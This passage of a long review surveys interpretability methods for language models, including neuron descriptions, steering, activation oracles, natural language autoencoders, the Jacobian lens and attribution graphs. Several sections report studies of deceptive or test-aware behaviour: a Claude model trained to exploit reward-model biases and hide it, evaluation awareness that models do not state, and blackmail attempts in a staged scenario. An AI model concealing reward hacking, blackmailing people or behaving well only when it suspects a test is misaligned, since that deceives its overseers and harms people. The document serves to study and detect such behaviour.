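In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs.

They first asked how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. For example, if a model has a loss of 2, it typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in loss would lower that to about 12.8%.

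They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

The last set of tests used descriptions written by AI agents. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions topics like Utah or Denver's football team, which would expose a wrong description of a Colorado neuron. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones. For strong activations, this repaired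 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron that a replacement could have repaired. This result is more important than the 95% accuracy because GPT-4's explanations from 2023 had failed when Huang and colleagues tested them causally.

Both the audit and the technical study concentrate on strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed that this matters by comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, the SAE-like networks that approximate an MLP. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. This helps reconcile the findings of 2023 and 2026, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and a mixture of meanings when weakly active, and the model depends mostly on the strong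 activations.

### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that some of the features transcoders learn resemble individual neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of a single neuron. In 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

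Neuron features were also more stable than the others when training was repeated from another seed. In a transcoder with 128,000 features, about 11,100 of the roughly 11,800 neuron features (94%) reappeared, compared with only about 5,400 of the other 116,000 or so (5%). Part of what a learned dictionary finds is therefore already present in the model's neurons.

The remaining features are still useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three-quarters of them, the transcoder had a feature that activated most strongly on the phrase, but almost none of the phrases had such a neuron. Yet the best neuron for each phrase separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly on average, which again shows that a good detection score does not prove that a unit represents the concept. A concept as narrow as one phrase may have no neuron of its own. Models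 with more neurons may do better. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, 20% of the phrases had a neuron that activated most strongly on them.

### Reading a neuron by its output

Most neuron descriptions summarise the text that activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream, using a lens that translates output vectors into words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and the automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name "John". The lens shows that its output makes "John" more likely, through the neuron's negative pole, which adds −w_out to the stream.

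Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, a neuron whose output encoded two unrelated concepts would have to add both every time, even when the context called for only one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

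Facts were more complicated, because making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Reading one of them can therefore reveal part of how a model recalls a fact, though editing it alone will seldom change what the model recalls.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found the same redundancy in grammar. Six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The team used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how much deleting neurons changed the model's predictions. Deleting all six gave a median of 4.99, a very large change. When the team instead kept those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more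 than 20% of all prompts, and deleted the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053. Deleting any single one of the six did almost nothing because the others made up for it, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

### Detection and steering

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words their outputs favoured. This required no training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when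 labels are available, but neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

Neurons did better at steering. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This makes sense, since the model itself adds this vector when the neuron is active, whereas a probe's direction only has to be good for reading. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study what fine-tuning changes in a model and whether "unlearning" methods remove knowledge or hide it.

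Steering a model with a neuron can succeed without showing what the neuron normally does. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* describes an experiment in which the output vector of each of the model's 442,368 neurons was added or subtracted, and the model was asked who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it replied that it was a smallpox virus. But even the smallest pushes were 1.25 times the typical length of the entire residual stream, far more than one neuron would be expected to contribute in ordinary use. The smallpox reply is therefore good evidence that the vector is related to smallpox, but poor evidence that the neuron has any part in how the model describes itself.

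### How many neurons a prediction needs

Naming neurons does not explain a prediction if the prediction depends on too many of them. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

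In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other families, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite and about 6 in Qwen3.

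Larger models are sparser, as Goodfire's argument would predict, but they are also harder to explain in full, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token, however accurate the labels are. The count is an upper limit on what an explanation needs, since it covers everything that goes into the prediction, and a question about one concept may involve only a few neurons. The count also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, and inneratom-ai plans to study Cammarata's 90% separately.

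The same study raises two doubts about the model that Tigges and colleagues chose. First, they left untouched the one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. Second, neurons in a mixture-of-experts model process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on what the token is.

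Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for groups of up to 128 neurons that the model used together. On new prompts, these groups explained the contribution of at least one layer to the prediction in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Some of the unexplained cases may be due to the limits of the search, and some to computations that involve many neurons at once.

These numbers help explain the more sceptical reactions to the essay. According to the summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they work together. Chris Potts of Stanford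 University, who had co-written the critique of GPT-4's explanations, regarded the essay as little more than a hunch. That was fair in October, but the technical study has since answered part of his criticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

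Another objection is that a description may fit a neuron on ordinary text but be wrong in situations that nobody has tested. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that anticipating harmful behaviour in such situations was one of the original reasons for studying a model's internals. People outside the leading companies also don't know whether the results carry over to those companies' unpublished architectures.

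### Why neurons mix things

The measurements above do not explain why a neuron responds to several things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation, called polysemanticity, from superposition, which is one possible explanation. Suppose a network represents two concepts with two neurons, the first concept as (1, 1) and the second as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons.

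Researchers disagree about which explanation fits language models, including researchers within Anthropic. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) appeared three months before the company's two-part study and starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition to increase their capacity. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples in image networks and thinks recursive generalization accounts for most of what remains.

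Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between them, arguing that trained transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more, since it has to carry the results of every layer in a few thousand dimensions. Another is that if concepts overlapped in both the stream and the neurons, the interference would add up, and the extra capacity probably wouldn't be worth the computation needed to correct it. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs were packing in extra computations, one would expect more active parts than neurons.

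The results on sparsity and descriptions fit this view but do not prove it, because a network could represent unrelated concepts with a neuron's weak activations, where descriptions work worst. A more direct test is whether the things that activate the same neuron are related. Someone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things, so an explanation such as the V shape deserves more confidence if it predicts something new, for instance that the neuron will also respond to V shapes that are not part of cats or cars.

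How neurons mix concepts matters most for editing. If they mix concepts arbitrarily, deleting a neuron to remove one concept could damage any other concept. If they mix related concepts, the damage should fall on related ones, where an engineer would know to look. But if Linsefors is right, even a neuron that represents a single concept would have an output vector that overlaps with the directions of other concepts in the residual stream, so anyone who steers with that vector would still have to check for interference.

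## Translating internal states into plain language

Labels for neurons and SAE features describe what parts of a model represent in general. Someone investigating one strange reply needs to know what the model represented at a particular word of that reply, and may not know which of the model's many active parts to look up. Several tools translate a single activation directly into words, with output ranging from a ranked list of tokens to whole paragraphs. Less constrained output can express more of what the activation represents, but it can also contain more fabricated detail.

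### The logit lens

The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that converts a transformer's last activation into token scores, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, as the model does before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Layers only add to the residual stream, so in late layers much of the final activation is already in place and the readout usually makes sense. Earlier layers may use different directions for the same word. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and W_U reads "Paris" along (1, 0) and "Rome" along (0, 1). If layer 10 stores "Paris" as (0, 1) and later layers swap the coordinates, the logit lens at layer 10 shows "Rome".

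Even a correct readout is only a list of single tokens. It cannot show how the tokens relate to one another, and it has no entry for a concept that takes two tokens, such as "prompt injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the second problem by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase from its text and comparing that direction with the activation, but the result is still a ranking of separate concepts that doesn't show how they relate.

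### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can answer in sentences. It is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wrote prompts with a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they added the activation v to the vector h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

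h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some were about an assistant that had been instructed in a system prompt to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate. Others came from seven classification datasets reworded as yes-or-no questions. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activation, and these questions can be made from any text. There were about a million examples in total, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU hours.

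Karvonen and colleagues then asked the oracle questions whose answers were not in the text. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never been given activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed a secret coded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

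Outside these tests, oracles have done worse. They aren't trained to express doubt, so they guess. They are also good at reconstructing nearby text, so a correct answer may come from the words around the activation and reveal nothing else about the model's state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment that controls for this. A model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. The experimenters picked 54 neutral phrases that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations over those phrases. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. The activations over those phrases may have contained little about the missing measurement, so the failures may not all be due to the oracle.

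The same study tested an oracle with questions about topics that the Chinese model Qwen3 avoids, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It is a copy of Qwen3 and has the same knowledge, but its fine-tuning had loosened the censorship. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends better conversational data and activations from several layers and positions, and identifies a better unsupervised training task as the likely source of the largest gains. But an oracle still answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and the question can suggest a plausible answer.

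### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rebuild activations as a sparse autoencoder does, but from a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

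L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm start based on summarisation. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features a language model would need there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the last activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the NLA explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, by the same measure used for SAEs.

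Reinforcement learning then raises the score. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and training makes the ones that produce better reconstructions more likely. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns "a rhyme about a rabbit" into (0.8, 0.6) and "a carrot recipe" into (0, 1). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write about the rhyme. The reconstructor also trains on these explanations to reduce its errors. The finished NLAs explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance.

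The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true. The reconstructor is trained too, so the two models can achieve a low loss with any text they use consistently. If the verbalizer wrote "a speech about whales" every time it received (0.6, 0.8), the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into (0.6, 0.8), and the loss would be zero. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* demonstrates the problem with an NLA for a small Qwen model. After a warm start on implausible statements, the NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

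The loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the variance explained went up. The warm start and a penalty on large changes to the verbalizer keep the text in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes that good reconstruction shows only that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

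### Editing the explanation

One way to find out is to change an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually rhymed with "rabbit". Explanations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength α:

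h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time. Some of the new lines were also odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The word "mouse" was also in the edited explanation, so the edit may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations taken from a single token of the system prompt, then added the resulting difference to the activation at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, although the edit contained no request for an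 odd number. The result is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the set-up is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the effect did not appear through the public API.

### Hidden codes and invented details

The verbalizer might also pass information to the reconstructor through a code that a human reader would miss, such as the order of the points or the choice of synonyms. Rewriting the explanation should destroy such a code. When the team shuffled the points, paraphrased them or translated them into French, the variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained much more, but condensing also removes information that anyone could read.

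Invented details are a bigger problem. One explanation for the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims about the input text and found many false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specifics such as names and quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation could get the subject right but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

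The checking model could compare these claims with the text. It can't do the same for a claim that the model under study is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick, and nobody knows whether such claims are false more or less often than claims it can check.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of made-up claims in the explanations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess. This limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which a judging model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved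 substantially, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make an explanation more useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. After the first 100, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer. The explanations did, however, do more than repeat what the model would report anyway. The team asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, using 32 wordings of the prompt. With almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text.

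### Detecting suspicion of a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and the results mean less if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Some models mention their suspicion in their written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in any of them. Two authors checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

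Because one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the method wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. Controls from real use are therefore essential. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate below 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. It exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

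The team also tried to change the model's measured awareness of being tested. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised this awareness in all six evaluations, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results agree, but each has another possible explanation. Test prompts are worded differently from realistic ones, so a verbalizer could pick up exam-like wording even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole transcript. Steering can keep the prompt the same, but it also adds the direction to the activations that the verbalizer reads. The measure can also miss awareness.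 In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how confident the model is that it is being tested.

### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who does not know what to look for. An AI agent had to find the common cause of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

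Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read explanations that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". SAE features revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

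Most attempts still failed, and the NLA had two advantages. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The team had also trained it at a layer where earlier work had found the hidden motive. NLAs trained at a later layer generated text about specific biases but not about reward models. When agents could search the original documents, search alone worked well, and adding the NLA gave no benefit.

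### Why Claude answered in Russian

The most practical result came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause. The explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. In all five transcripts the team examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it did so, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

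The model seemed to treat very weak clues as evidence that the user was really a native speaker of another language. The team therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples with this error.

The NLA was useful here for diagnosis, and the fault was in the training data. Suppressing "Russian" in the activations might have hidden one symptom, but the next version of the model would have learned the same habit from the same examples. The NLA also had the advantage of not needing a question. Someone using an activation oracle would have had to guess that the user's native language mattered, and asking the oracle about Russian might have biased its answer toward yes.

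An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text before explaining them. Averaging worked well for signs that a model was making up a record, which lasted for many tokens, but it made a secret word that was represented mainly at one point harder to recover.

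### Concepts a model can report

In July 2026 Anthropic described a much cheaper tool that corrects the main weakness of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each input number affects each output number. For layer ℓ, the team calculated

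J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This is the effect of an activation at position t on the final activation at the same or a later position t′, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves h unchanged. In the earlier example, where later layers swap the two coordinates, J_ℓ would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), so a lens using J_ℓ would correctly show "Paris". Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to use a word from that word's role in one particular text.

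Only about 25 of the resulting word directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, where information becomes available to many mental processes at once, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The press picked up the name J-space, as in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

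Swapping these directions can change the model's answer, which is evidence that the model uses them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team exchanged the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the prediction became "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the "spider" direction took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" direction probably doesn't just encode the answer "8".

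The same direction can also affect the model's answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept had barely appeared in the J-lens.

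### What lies outside

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, after subtracting what a random set of directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full direction for each of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder outside it. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

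Much of the model's routine work does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the team swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". It then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

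Deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions nearly to zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage.

The J-lens can also help with auditing. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication question, while the logit lens showed neither. In a version of the blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5, the team also deleted directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The number of runs in which the model attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13, and the share in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. This is stronger evidence than the NLA experiments provided that recognising a test affects behaviour,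 although the model still refused in most runs.

A J-lens readout requires only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual scoring step, and it cannot invent a quotation or a story. But it shares the logit lens's other limits: it names single tokens without showing how they fit together, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. An empty readout is also weak evidence that a model has no harmful intention, because a behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

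## Tracing how concepts combine in a computation

The J-lens can show that a model represents "spider" while computing the answer "8", but not which earlier parts of the model produced "spider" or which later parts used it. An engineer needs to know both to repair a mistake. Suppose a model answers "Houston" when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have linked Dallas to the wrong state, or Texas to the wrong capital. Finding "Texas" among the active concepts points to the second mistake, but the engineer still has to find the part of the model that turns "Texas" into a city and check what else depends on that part.

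### Replacing the MLPs

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this job. One SAE can describe the vector that enters an MLP and another the vector that leaves it, but the MLP's non-linear neurons lie in between, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder stands in for the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features:

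a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Each feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by the feature's strength, so researchers can use multiplication to calculate what it contributes to later features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tried this on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

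Models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer turns this into a long chain of near-identical features. To shorten such chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

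ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

Replacing a model's MLPs with CLT features produces only a rough copy of the model, because errors build up from layer to layer. The best copy of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or that were easy for it to predict.

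### Building an attribution graph

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues make a separate copy for each prompt. They add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention between words, and the factors that rescale the stream, at their values from the original run. The copy then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, and the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold.

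The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s, and w_s→t adds up every direct route from the vectors that s writes to the vector that t reads, including routes through the fixed attention. A feature's input is the sum of these effects. Suppose the feature "say Austin" has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error node. The total is 5.5, so it activates. Without "Texas" the total would be 2.5, and it would stay silent.

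The result is an attribution graph, with features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs as nodes and these effects as edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is

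B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A person then groups features that play the same role, such as three features for "digital" in different cases and contexts.

The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

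### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both feed "say Austin". The other route, a shortcut, runs more directly from Dallas to Austin.

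Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The team then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

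The changes in the output are the best evidence here, because the tests don't force them to match the graph. During these tests, the team holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer match the graph automatically. The output changes show that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" step, but not how much of the answer comes from the shortcut.

Tracing a feature's connections can also show that its label is wrong. For "36+59=", Haiku uses one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit, where a "6 + 9" feature promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers had mistaken this feature, based on ordinary text examples, for one that represents any sum ending in 5. An engineer relying on that label would expect editing the feature to affect 7 + 8 too. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98,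 as if it had kept the estimated size of the sum but taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 didn't quite fit this pattern, giving 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

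### What the graphs leave out

Many of the failures occur because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show why the model attended to that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

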